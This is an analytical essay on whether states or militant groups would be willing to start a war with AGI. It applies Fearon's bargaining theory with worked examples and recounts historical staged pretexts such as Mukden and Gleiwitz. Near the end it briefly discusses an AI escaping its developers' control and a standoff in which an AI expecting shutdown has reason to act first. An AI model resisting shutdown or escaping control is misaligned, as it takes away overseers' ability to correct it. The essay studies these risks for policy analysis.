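# Would a government or militant group use AGI to start a war? The evidence on willingness

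## What the question asks and how it divides into parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. Researchers have warned for years that a government or an armed group could use powerful AI for violence, including war. Most of the debate is about capability, meaning what an actor is able to do. Willingness is an actor's readiness to do something it is able to do. Many governments, for example, could start a war but don't want to. The actors considered here are governments, with their armed forces and secret services, and militant groups, which are armed organisations outside government, including those that governments call terrorist.

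### How near AI stood to AGI in late 2026

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how much ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against that standard. The score covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total, and uses adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills, so a government or militant group with AGI in this sense would still have to get soldiers, trucks and ammunition elsewhere.

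Newer models have surpassed those scores. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society, a scholarly association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man offered a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

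Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used a narrower standard for AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. By that standard, Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Given a two-sentence request, the model planned a business that Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have found impressive from a student team at the end of a semester, but Mollick doubted that it could yet run the business unaided. In the same month, AI helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem in mathematics, though people still set the research agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

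In late 2026, AI was at AGI or a little short of it, depending on the definition. It was still poor at keeping a long, complex project going on its own, and a military campaign is such a project.

### Where the worry comes from

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave the worry its first broad treatment in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed an Oxford workshop of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. They looked about five years ahead, so human-level AI was mostly outside their scope. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they judged harm from the victim's point of view. They argued that because AI systems are cheap to run and easy to copy, more actors can carry out a given attack, those who already could can repeat it faster, and some targets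 that weren't worth the effort become worth attacking.

All of that concerns capability. The authors discuss willingness in one paragraph, where they suggest that an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, and who never sees the victim, may be readier to strike. They cite the post-traumatic stress that drone operators frequently develop. If killing from a distance still distresses people, machines that take them further from the act could reduce that distress. This is plausible, but the authors give no case in which distance made an unwilling actor willing. They also set aside dangers that arise between rivals without malice, such as a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act too fast. It is unclear whether this excludes a war started by a government that believed it was defending itself.

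Five years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) extended this worry to catastrophes in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Their chapter on malicious use opens with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and soon states that "there will always be those with the worst of intentions". Much of their argument depends on this claim. They wrote that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skill and access to make one, so AI that multiplies this number multiplies the risk. This holds only if the people who gain the ability through AI are as likely to want a pandemic as those who already have it. They may be more likely to want one if long scientific training screens out violent people, or less likely if the most determined people have already acquired the skill.

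The paper lists people who might want to do harm: psychopaths and sociopaths, estimated at around 3% of the population; workers whose livelihoods automation destroys; and people who believe in letting AI displace humanity. But having such a trait or grievance is very different from plotting harm, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of these people would act.

Later assessments also emphasized capability. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 75 experts, notes that researchers debate how likely AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks are. It attributes the disagreement largely to different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks and how well that will work. It does not include the number of people who would want to carry out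 such an attack among the reasons for disagreement.

### Four ways to start a war with AGI

A government could use AGI to plan and fight a war of its own, giving it the work of staff officers, intelligence analysts and weapons engineers. This might make leaders more willing to fight as well as better at it. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that autonomous weapons would let an aggressor attack without endangering its own soldiers, and that a government that loses no soldiers faces less public scrutiny.

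An actor that has already decided on war could instead use AGI to fabricate a pretext, such as a recording of an enemy general giving an order he never gave, or a trail of evidence for a staged attack. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings. The deception would target the public at home and governments abroad, and the fighting that follows might not involve AI.

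Another form is catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately provokes a war between two others. It depends on defeating attribution, the process of establishing who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that AI could help cyberattackers hide, and that a victim might then retaliate against an uninvolved country by mistake. Someone who wants a catalytic war would try to cause that mistake. Since the provoker needs no army, this is probably the form most open to a militant group.

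Lastly, a state with a lead in AGI could start a preventive war to keep it, striking a rival before that rival becomes stronger. AGI would then be a motive for the war, but not necessarily a tool in it. A state that destroys a rival's data centres with existing missiles is fighting over AGI without using it. Hendrycks and colleagues used a hypothetical case to show how far rivalry might push leaders. In it, a government sees a 99% chance of losing a war if it forgoes some dangerous military use of AI, and a 10% chance of human extinction if it goes ahead. They argued that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk.

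A war that nobody chose is a different problem. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which automated defences on both sides mistake an error for an attack and retaliate before people can step in. Willingness matters in this scenario only at an earlier stage, when governments decide to automate.

### Who wants a war

War costs lives and money, and those who start one generally want something they expect it to bring, hardly ever war for its own sake. In *Why Nations Fight*, Lebow (2010) sorted the motives of states into fear, interest, standing and revenge. In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2013), Lebow described the data, which cover all wars between states since 1648 that involved great powers or aspiring ones, and list the initiators of each war and their motives. Most of the wars were started to gain standing or to get even with states that had earlier seized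 territory. Only a minority were started for security or material gain.

Historians have to infer motives from what leaders said and did, and someone else might classify several of these wars differently. The data also leave out militant groups and wars among minor states. But if Lebow is right, we can't judge a government's willingness to start a war from its material interests alone, because a government with little to gain may still start one over a humiliation.

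Rulers have presented their wars as just, whatever their motives. *War Manifestos* (Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, 2018) studies the documents in which sovereigns set out their "just causes" for going to war. The collection holds over 350 of these documents, according to the paper's 2017 abstract, dating from the late fifteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and written in languages from Latin to Classical Chinese. Modern governments commonly plead self-defence. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that the legal terms of self-defence have grown steadily more permissive and more useful to strong states, so that rules that once seemed to radically restrict the use of force now expand it.

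"Destructive goal" is a poor label to sort actors by. A government that bombs a rival's AI laboratories will call the attack defence, the rival will call it aggression, and both may be sincere. Anyone who counted only the actors that admit to wanting destruction would find a few militant groups and almost no governments. It is more useful to say that an actor has a destructive goal if it is ready to bring about a war, whatever it hopes to gain and whatever it calls the war.

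### Opportunity and willingness

Scholars of war were separating means from motives long before AI. The political scientists Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr built a framework on this distinction, called "opportunity and willingness", in which war requires both. Opportunity is whatever makes war possible for an actor, such as weapons, money and an enemy within reach. Willingness is what leads the actor to choose war over its other options.

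Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) sets out why opportunity alone explains so little about war. War harms the states that fight it, so a state with the means to fight still needs a reason to do so. Assuming that all states have the same reason does not help, because states of similar strength would then behave alike, and they do not.

Most and Starr distrusted grand theories that claim to hold everywhere, since such models work only under particular conditions. *Opportunity and Willingness as a Pre-Theoretical Framework In Explaining Wars* (2018) calls their own framework "pre-theoretical". It singles out no concrete factor, such as power, as the cause of war. Instead, it provides two headings, opportunity and willingness, under which an analyst must fill in the causes case by case, so the framework by itself predicts nothing. Starr (1991), in *Opportunity and Willingness and the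 Nexus Between Internal and External Conflict*, applied it to revolution and collective violence as well as to war between states, so it can also cover militant groups.

Researchers have mostly measured opportunity by physical closeness, which is easy to read off a map, but willingness has been harder to measure. The same difficulty may explain why writers on AI focus on capability, since a laboratory can test what a model can do but has no comparable test of whether a government would choose to start a war.

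### The likelihood as a product

For AGI the two headings divide further. Before a given actor starts a war with AGI, it must have the aim, get access to AGI, prefer AGI to other means, and carry the plan through. The probability that all four happen, for one actor over one period, is a product:

P(aim) × P(access, given aim) × P(preference, given aim and access) × P(completion, given aim, access and preference)

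The terms with "given" in them are conditional probabilities, the chance of one thing if others are true. The condition changes the probability. For example, a militant group that wants to start a war will try harder than the average group to get AGI, and more police will probably be watching it.

- **Aim.** A government that would fight for a neighbour's province has the aim; one that would only ever negotiate for it does not.
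- **Access.** A defence ministry may run its own copy of a model, while a group in hiding may have only a public service, whose provider can refuse it.
- **Preference.** Insurgents who want to drag a neighbouring country into their war might have AGI to hand and still choose a border raid, because their fighters know how to do one.
- **Completion.** Officials who plan to fake a pretext may lose their nerve, or go ahead and see a journalist expose the fake.

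Aim and preference concern willingness, while access concerns capability. Completion depends on both, since an actor may abandon a plan or fail to carry it out. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a very small value for any one of them keeps the product small. Someone who argues from capability alone is in effect assuming that aim and preference are certain.

An actor can get AGI before it forms the aim, although the formula suggests the opposite order. If Brundage and colleagues are right that anonymity and distance make people more willing to attack, some actors will form the aim only once they have AGI, and any estimate of the first term has to include them.

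The product also describes a single actor. With many actors, the chance that at least one starts a war is one minus the chance that all of them refrain. If they decide independently, we can find the chance that all refrain by multiplying together each actor's chance of refraining. It shrinks as AGI spreads, even if each new owner is unlikely to start a war. But rival governments do not decide independently, because each watches the others and may attack out of fear that a rival will.

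### Learning from past cases

Estimates for the four factors have to come largely from history, although no past actor had AGI. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. To estimate the chance that a government would fake a pretext, for example, one would start with the share of past governments on the brink of war that did so.

The forecast then depends on which cases the forecaster chooses as comparable, known as the reference class. A cult that expects the end of the world belongs to the class of all armed groups, the class of religious ones, and the very small class of groups that hoped to bring the end about. Each class gives a different rate. The last most resembles the cult, but it has so few members that adding or removing one case would change the rate a great deal.

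Selection effects, which distort the evidence when the cases people can see are not typical of all cases, are harder to correct. A staged provocation that worked perfectly may still be taken as genuine, and a plot that its planners dropped after a week may have left no trace, so the record can err in either direction. Lebow's data have a selection effect because they include only wars that began. They can be used to work out how often revenge lay behind a war, but not how often a vengeful government goes to war, because they leave out the vengeful governments that stayed at peace.

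## Theories of why leaders choose war, and what AGI would alter

Because war harms both sides, two governments should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting, yet wars keep happening. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a theory of war has to explain why. Greed, fear of a neighbour and the lack of a world police force may explain why a government threatens war, but they don't explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. Fearon's answer is a common starting point for people who ask whether AGI would make war more likely.

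### The bargain that war replaces

Suppose two states, A and B, are in dispute over a province worth 1, which they could divide. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning, and the war costs each side 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Neither will settle for less than 0.4, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and the costs are c(A) and c(B), the acceptable shares for A run from p − c(A) to p + c(B), a range as wide as the two costs added together.

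A stronger army shifts this range of settlements but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.9 and both sides knew it, they would agree to a split that gave A a share between 0.8 and 1. So in this model, AGI that makes one state far stronger does not by itself cause a war, because the weaker state accepts a smaller share.

Fearon's costs of war also reflect a state's willingness to fight, because he defined them relative to what is at stake. A state that cares little about the province therefore has a high cost of war, even if it would lose few soldiers.

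The result holds only if leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival. Fearon thought few ever had, with Hitler as a possible exception. The prize must also be divisible. A throne is hard to divide, but Fearon argued that states can usually pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really cases of the commitment problem, discussed below.

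The model also assumes that nobody values fighting for its own sake. Lebow found that most wars between major states began over standing or revenge, which casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose that punishing A is worth 0.25 to B, whatever happens to the province. B now values war at 0.65 and A still values it at 0.4. Together they want 1.05 from a prize worth 1, so no deal can satisfy both. AGI would affect who wins a war between such enemies without being the reason they fight.

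### Strength that a rival does not believe

Two sides can fail to reach an available deal if one has private information, meaning knowledge about its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. Suppose AGI raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, but B does not believe it. A expects 0.8 from war and will accept no less. B thinks the odds are still even, so it expects 0.4 from war and will concede no more than 0.6. They fight, although B would have conceded at least 0.8 had it known the truth.

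B has no reason to believe what A says about its AGI, because a weaker A would make the same claims to get a better deal. A may also lose too much of its advantage by proving them. If A's system has found a way into B's military networks, for example, B could learn from a demonstration what to repair.

Fearon illustrated this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince the Russians just by telling them so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Russia kept refusing to compromise, and Japan attacked.

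A rival's AI may be harder to assess than its army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

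Scholars disagree about whether this danger passes once AGI arrives. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which rivals can only guess at each other's progress, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's remedy also requires openness, but in Fearon's model a state that is ahead has good reasons to keep its methods secret.

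AI also affects leaders' judgment. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing systems could flood leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AGI might instead correct for the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions. But even an AGI that analysed information perfectly would have to work with what the other side chose to reveal.

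### A promise that a stronger state will not keep

War can also break out between states that know everything about each other. In that case, a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon traced preventive war to this commitment problem.

Suppose B is declining, with a 0.5 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.1 chance once A has AGI. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, as before. The province provides 0.1 of its value now and 0.9 in the future.

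If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole of the present benefit today, which is worth 0.1. Later, A will be able to expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and won't accept less in a deal, so B will get at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to B, so B fights. A would promise B a larger future share, since a war now hurts A too, but nobody could hold A to the promise.

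Peace is possible if B's decline is smaller. If B's later chance of winning is 0.4, its later share could be as high as 0.5. Peace is then worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to B, so it need not fight. But this assumes that A lets B keep everything the two sides save by avoiding a later war. In Fearon's model, A, the rising state, takes all of that saving and leaves B only the 0.3 it could get by fighting later. Peace is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to B, so B attacks.

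| B's later chance of winning | War now | Peace, if A later takes all the savings | Peace, if B later keeps all the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | 0.595 |

With these costs, B fights no matter what A offers if B's later chance is below about 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.43, whether B fights depends on how generous it expects A to be.

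A declining state can have a reason to attack a rival even if it does not expect the rival to attack first. As Fearon put it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the price of oil. Similarly, a government could attack a rival's AGI programme while believing that the rival had no plans for war.

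The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal steps instead of one, then at the first step war is worth 0.4 to B and peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, even if A later drives the hardest bargain it can. Peace remains worth more than war at every later step, because each loss is small enough for A to make up with a concession today. So an AGI that redesigned itself and overturned the military balance within months would be much more dangerous than one whose effects took twenty years to reach factories and armies. Rendall and colleagues think the fast version is possible. Fearon, in his 2025 essay for the Kreps collection, expects delays, because even a brilliant weapon design has to go through engineering, production and training before an army can use it.

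A rising state that sees the danger of preventive war can try to give away some of its new strength. Fearon's 1995 article compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. A state with AGI could share access with its rival, although the rival might not trust a system that the other state had built and could switch off. Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that AGI could help states monitor agreements and bind themselves to keep them. This would remove the cause of preventive war in this model, but it is unclear how a government would bind itself to a machine that it could later replace.

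Commitments also fail when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.35 if it waits for B to attack, and fighting loses each side 0.10 of the value of what they dispute. A will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.55 of the disputed value, and B only if A gets at most 0.45. Some deals would leave both sides better off than war, but under any deal at least one side would gain by breaking it with a surprise attack. AGI could create such an advantage if it let an attacker blind the enemy's forces at the outset.

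Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. A first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war. If a new technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, a cautious leader has more reason to avoid war.

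### Leaders and groups that gain from a losing war

The model so far treats each state as one person who bears the burden of war and enjoys the gains. In practice, soldiers and citizens bear most of the burden. Fearon called this "very important empirically" but left it out of the model.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, showed how a leader's interest in staying in power can lead to war. Suppose a president will certainly lose office after a humiliating settlement, and the country has a 30% chance of winning a war. The country would do better to accept 30% of what is in dispute than to fight for an expected 20% once the war's damage is counted. The president would do better to fight, because only fighting offers a chance of staying in power, here 30%. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, applied similar reasoning to leaders already at war.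 Some expect prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat would be little worse for them, so they keep fighting for a victory.

A president desperate to stay in power might order an AGI-assisted operation that a secure president would refuse, even if the general staff gave it only a one-in-five chance of success. In these cases, at least, the leader's position at home is a better guide to willingness than the quality of the AI. A rival also cannot easily deter such a leader by threatening the country, because the leader was not held back by the country's losses in the first place.

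The theory fits militant groups only in part. Fearon noted that a small state or group, such as the Chechens, may fight a war it expects to lose so that it becomes known as hard to subdue. Such a group is still bargaining, and a government could in principle offer it concessions. But if a group wants to provoke a war between two governments, others would suffer nearly all the losses, and the governments can't offer the group concessions if they don't know it is involved. The two-sided model leaves out such a group, so we can't use it to estimate how many would try.

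### Would a state start a war over AGI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war, then applied them to three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to fighting. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

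Fearon's model alone implies a higher risk than this. A state with a monopoly on AGI might have a 0.9 chance of winning now and a 0.5 chance once its rival catches up. War would then be worth 0.8 to it and peace at most 0.64. For a state that expects its rival to gain a monopoly, as in the earlier example, war is worth 0.4 and peace at most 0.28. According to the model, both states should attack, so something outside it must be restraining them if the risk is low.

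One possible reason a monopolist is the likelier attacker is that it has already seen what its AGI can do, while a state without AGI would be going to war over a forecast. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A's AGI will have the predicted effect, the best available peace is worth 0.46 to B, and it can wait. On these numbers, B would fight regardless of A's offer only if it were more than two-thirds sure of the effect.

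Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from the RAND study that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Experts who persuade governments to take AGI seriously may therefore be adding to the pressure for an attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers to be less inclined to fight over superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if they dismiss it as science fiction. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China are more often sceptical than those in the United States that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. But such scepticism may not last as AI improves.

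A preventive attack would also be hard to carry out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that rival powers could deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher's reply, argues that this threat isn't credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, saw a good deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, and cited the idea of a disarming preventive strike as an example.

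The most important obstacle is that both countries have nuclear weapons. In his 2025 essay, Fearon argues that AGI would cancel their effect only if it allowed a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, or to defend itself almost perfectly. A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to go right together, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, so even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival can also hide its weapons, move them and add decoys. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade, and they would still do so if a rival used AGI to build a vast economic lead.

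Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of destruction. The side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. If this is right, AGI will matter less in such a confrontation than how much each government wants what is at stake. The argument applies only to states with secure nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker seize territory from a state without them, or win marginal territory from a nuclear power, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help the attacker.

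Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think leaders might take that risk again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race for AGI could also make the existing quarrel over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

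Rendall and colleagues disagree more sharply with Fearon about superintelligence. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something we cannot yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine, and that people guessing how a superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason for uncertainty but a weaker reason to expect an attack, because a government would have to risk its own cities without knowing whether superintelligence could defeat deterrence.

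Leaders might choose war because of a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, in the Kreps collection, stresses that what leaders believe about AGI can matter more than what it can do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape deterrence may still strike. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will go first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find a contradiction in the case for racing. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, the trailing state has a strong reason to attack before it loses.

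*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to change the belief that coming second would be a catastrophe. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the model, this would raise a declining state's chance of winning a later war, and so make peace more valuable to it.

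### How AGI differs from earlier weapons

Nuclear weapons made war between their owners so destructive that almost any settlement became preferable. AGI has no such fixed effect, because it is a general-purpose technology that can serve many kinds of attack and defence. OpenAI has observed that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. A rival would also find it harder to tell what a state was doing with AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps collection, note that nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A state that used its AGI only for business could not easily prove it.

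**Precision.** Accurate weapons and unmanned forces would reduce what each side loses by fighting. If that loss drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of deals in the first example shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. A side that expects to grow weaker also has more reason to attack. In the earlier example, where B's chance of winning was going to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, peace was worth up to 0.55 to B and war 0.4. With the smaller losses, peace is worth at most 0.478 and war 0.48, so B attacks. In theory, then, precision makes war more likely, as long as both sides expect it to keep their losses down. It is less certain that leaders respond this way. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) reports that existing research suggests unmanned forces might affect readiness to use lethal force, but that the effect is unclear.

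Better aim may also help defenders. Attackers have to cross open ground, where a defender with good surveillance can hit them, so Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence once more than one state had it. A would-be conqueror would then have a lower chance of winning, along with lower costs of fighting.

**Secrecy and weak attribution.** Retaliation deters only if the victim knows whom to punish. If retaliation would mean a loss of 0.3 for an attacker, and the victim identifies the attacker half the time, the expected loss is 0.15. Mueller warns that sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks on AGI projects could remain covert. But secrecy is of little use for taking territory or winning concessions, because a state must reveal itself to occupy land or make a demand. It mostly helps those who want to cause damage or delay, or to provoke a war between others.

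Secrecy can also restrain an attacker. Fearon suggests that if both sides fear hidden intruders in their own military networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, which would mildly discourage war. If only one side could find and remove the intruders, the effect would reverse.

**Leaders might need fewer people's consent.** A leader who wants a war has always needed officers to plan it and soldiers to fight it, and some of them may refuse. Fearon's essay cites a warning that heads of state or military officials could use AI to build a workforce loyal to them alone. That would remove a check on leaders who want war for their own reasons. It could also make their threats less believable. In Fearon's 1995 account, a leader can show resolve by making a public threat that would be politically damaging to abandon. A leader who answers to nobody can bluff without that risk,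 so rivals have more trouble telling when the threat is real.

However, the same loyal machines might make a ruler feel safe at home, which would leave less reason to gamble on a war. It is unclear from the theory which effect would be larger.

A government could even remove its leader from the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The commitment problem may explain why, since a threat is easier to believe if nobody can call it off. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An automated threat could prevent an attack by making it hopeless, but it would also remove the person who might have noticed a false alarm.

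**Systems and suppliers that refuse.** Soldiers can disobey, but no earlier weapon could refuse orders or be withdrawn by its manufacturer mid-campaign. If a developer trains its AI to decline certain orders or restricts how customers use it, leaders are less sure of having access to it, which makes war less attractive. This restrains militant groups more than governments, which can also pressure a supplier, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. If rivals could verify that a state's AI would refuse to help with aggression, and the state could not retrain or replace that AI, the state's promises of peace could be more believable, which might ease the commitment problem. Bargaining theory gives little guidance on such refusals because in Fearon's model a state's military power always does what the state wants.

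**Fear of losing control.** A government that thinks its own AGI might escape its control has a reason to keep it away from weapons. If it fears the same of a rival's AGI, it has a reason to go to war. In the earlier example of the milder decline, with costs of 0.1, B could get as much as 0.55 from peace. If B also thinks there is a 40% chance that A's system will escape control and leave B with nothing in the future, the best peace is worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.37, and B prefers a war that would stop the project. A has a strong incentive to promise that its system is safe, and B has no good way to check.

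In the extreme case, the AI becomes a party to the conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects that they will shut it down, and each has an incentive to move first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Fearon lists AI with aims of its own among the problems AGI might pose, but says he has no considered view on it.

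## What governments did to start wars and with earlier powerful weapons

We can use bargaining theory to work out when a government would gain from fighting, but we have to look at history to learn how often governments act on such reasons. Two parts of that history are most relevant to the question about AGI. Several governments invented an attack to justify a war they had already chosen. Others had to decide whether to use a powerful new weapon they had acquired, or whether to strike first as a rival acquired one.

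### Three invented attacks

In 1931, the Kwantung Army was the Japanese force that guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On the night of September 18, some of its officers set off a small explosion beside the track near Mukden and blamed Chinese troops. The explosion damaged about a metre and a half of rail, and a train crossed the spot safely minutes later. By the next evening the Japanese had taken the city, and within five months they held all the major towns in Manchuria.

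Two staff officers, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, had planned the operation. At first they hoped to provoke the Chinese into an incident, but when the war minister in Tokyo sent a general to restrain the army, they decided to stage one themselves. Their commander was appalled but then gave his approval. Historians still disagree about how far the officers acted alone. Sadako Ogata stressed that they defied orders from Tokyo, while James Crowley argued that they and the civilian leaders wanted much the same thing. On either account, a few officers committed the whole country, so anyone who judged Japan's willingness by its cabinet would have been wrong.

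The deception largely failed abroad. Japan's delegate told the League of Nations that his government was trying to contain a "local incident" while the army was seizing towns far from Mukden. In 1932 a League commission under the Earl of Lytton rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, although it did not accuse Japan of planting the bomb. By then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria, and it left the League rather than give that state up.

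On August 22, 1939, Hitler told his generals that he had decided in the spring on a conflict with Poland, and that he feared only that "some swine or other" would propose mediation (*Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, German History in Documents and Images). His reasons resemble those of Fearon's declining state. He claimed that Germany could hold out economically for only a few more years, that British rearmament had hardly begun, and that Germany's advantages would be gone in two or three years. But Fearon's declining state would accept a good enough deal if it could trust that the deal would be kept, whereas Hitler feared being offered one.

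According to notes of a second speech that day, which the history site PHDN reproduces from the Nuremberg trial, he promised "a propagandist cause for starting the war". He said it did not matter whether the cause was plausible, because nobody would ask the victor about the truth afterwards.

Alfred Naujocks, an officer of the SS intelligence service, described the result in a sworn statement of November 1945, also on PHDN. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, told him that the foreign press and German propaganda needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks. Naujocks and a handful of men were to seize the radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border, and hold it long enough for a Polish speaker to broadcast a call to fight the Germans. The Gestapo supplied a prisoner to leave at the scene. For another staged incident, the Gestapo's chief planned to kill a dozen condemned men, put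 them in Polish uniforms and show the bodies to journalists. Naujocks carried out the raid on the evening of August 31, and Germany invaded Poland the next morning. He had reason to stress that he acted on orders, but his account fits what Hitler had told the generals.

The Germans timed the deception to fit the army's schedule. Hitler first set the invasion for August 26, and, according to TracesOfWar's *Gleiwitz incident*, Heydrich at once told his teams to get ready. In a speech to the Reichstag on September 1, published by German History in Documents and Images as *Hitler's Declaration of War*, Hitler presented Germans as the victims. Britain and France declared war on Germany two days later, so the pretext did not keep the two governments he most wanted to stay neutral out of the war.

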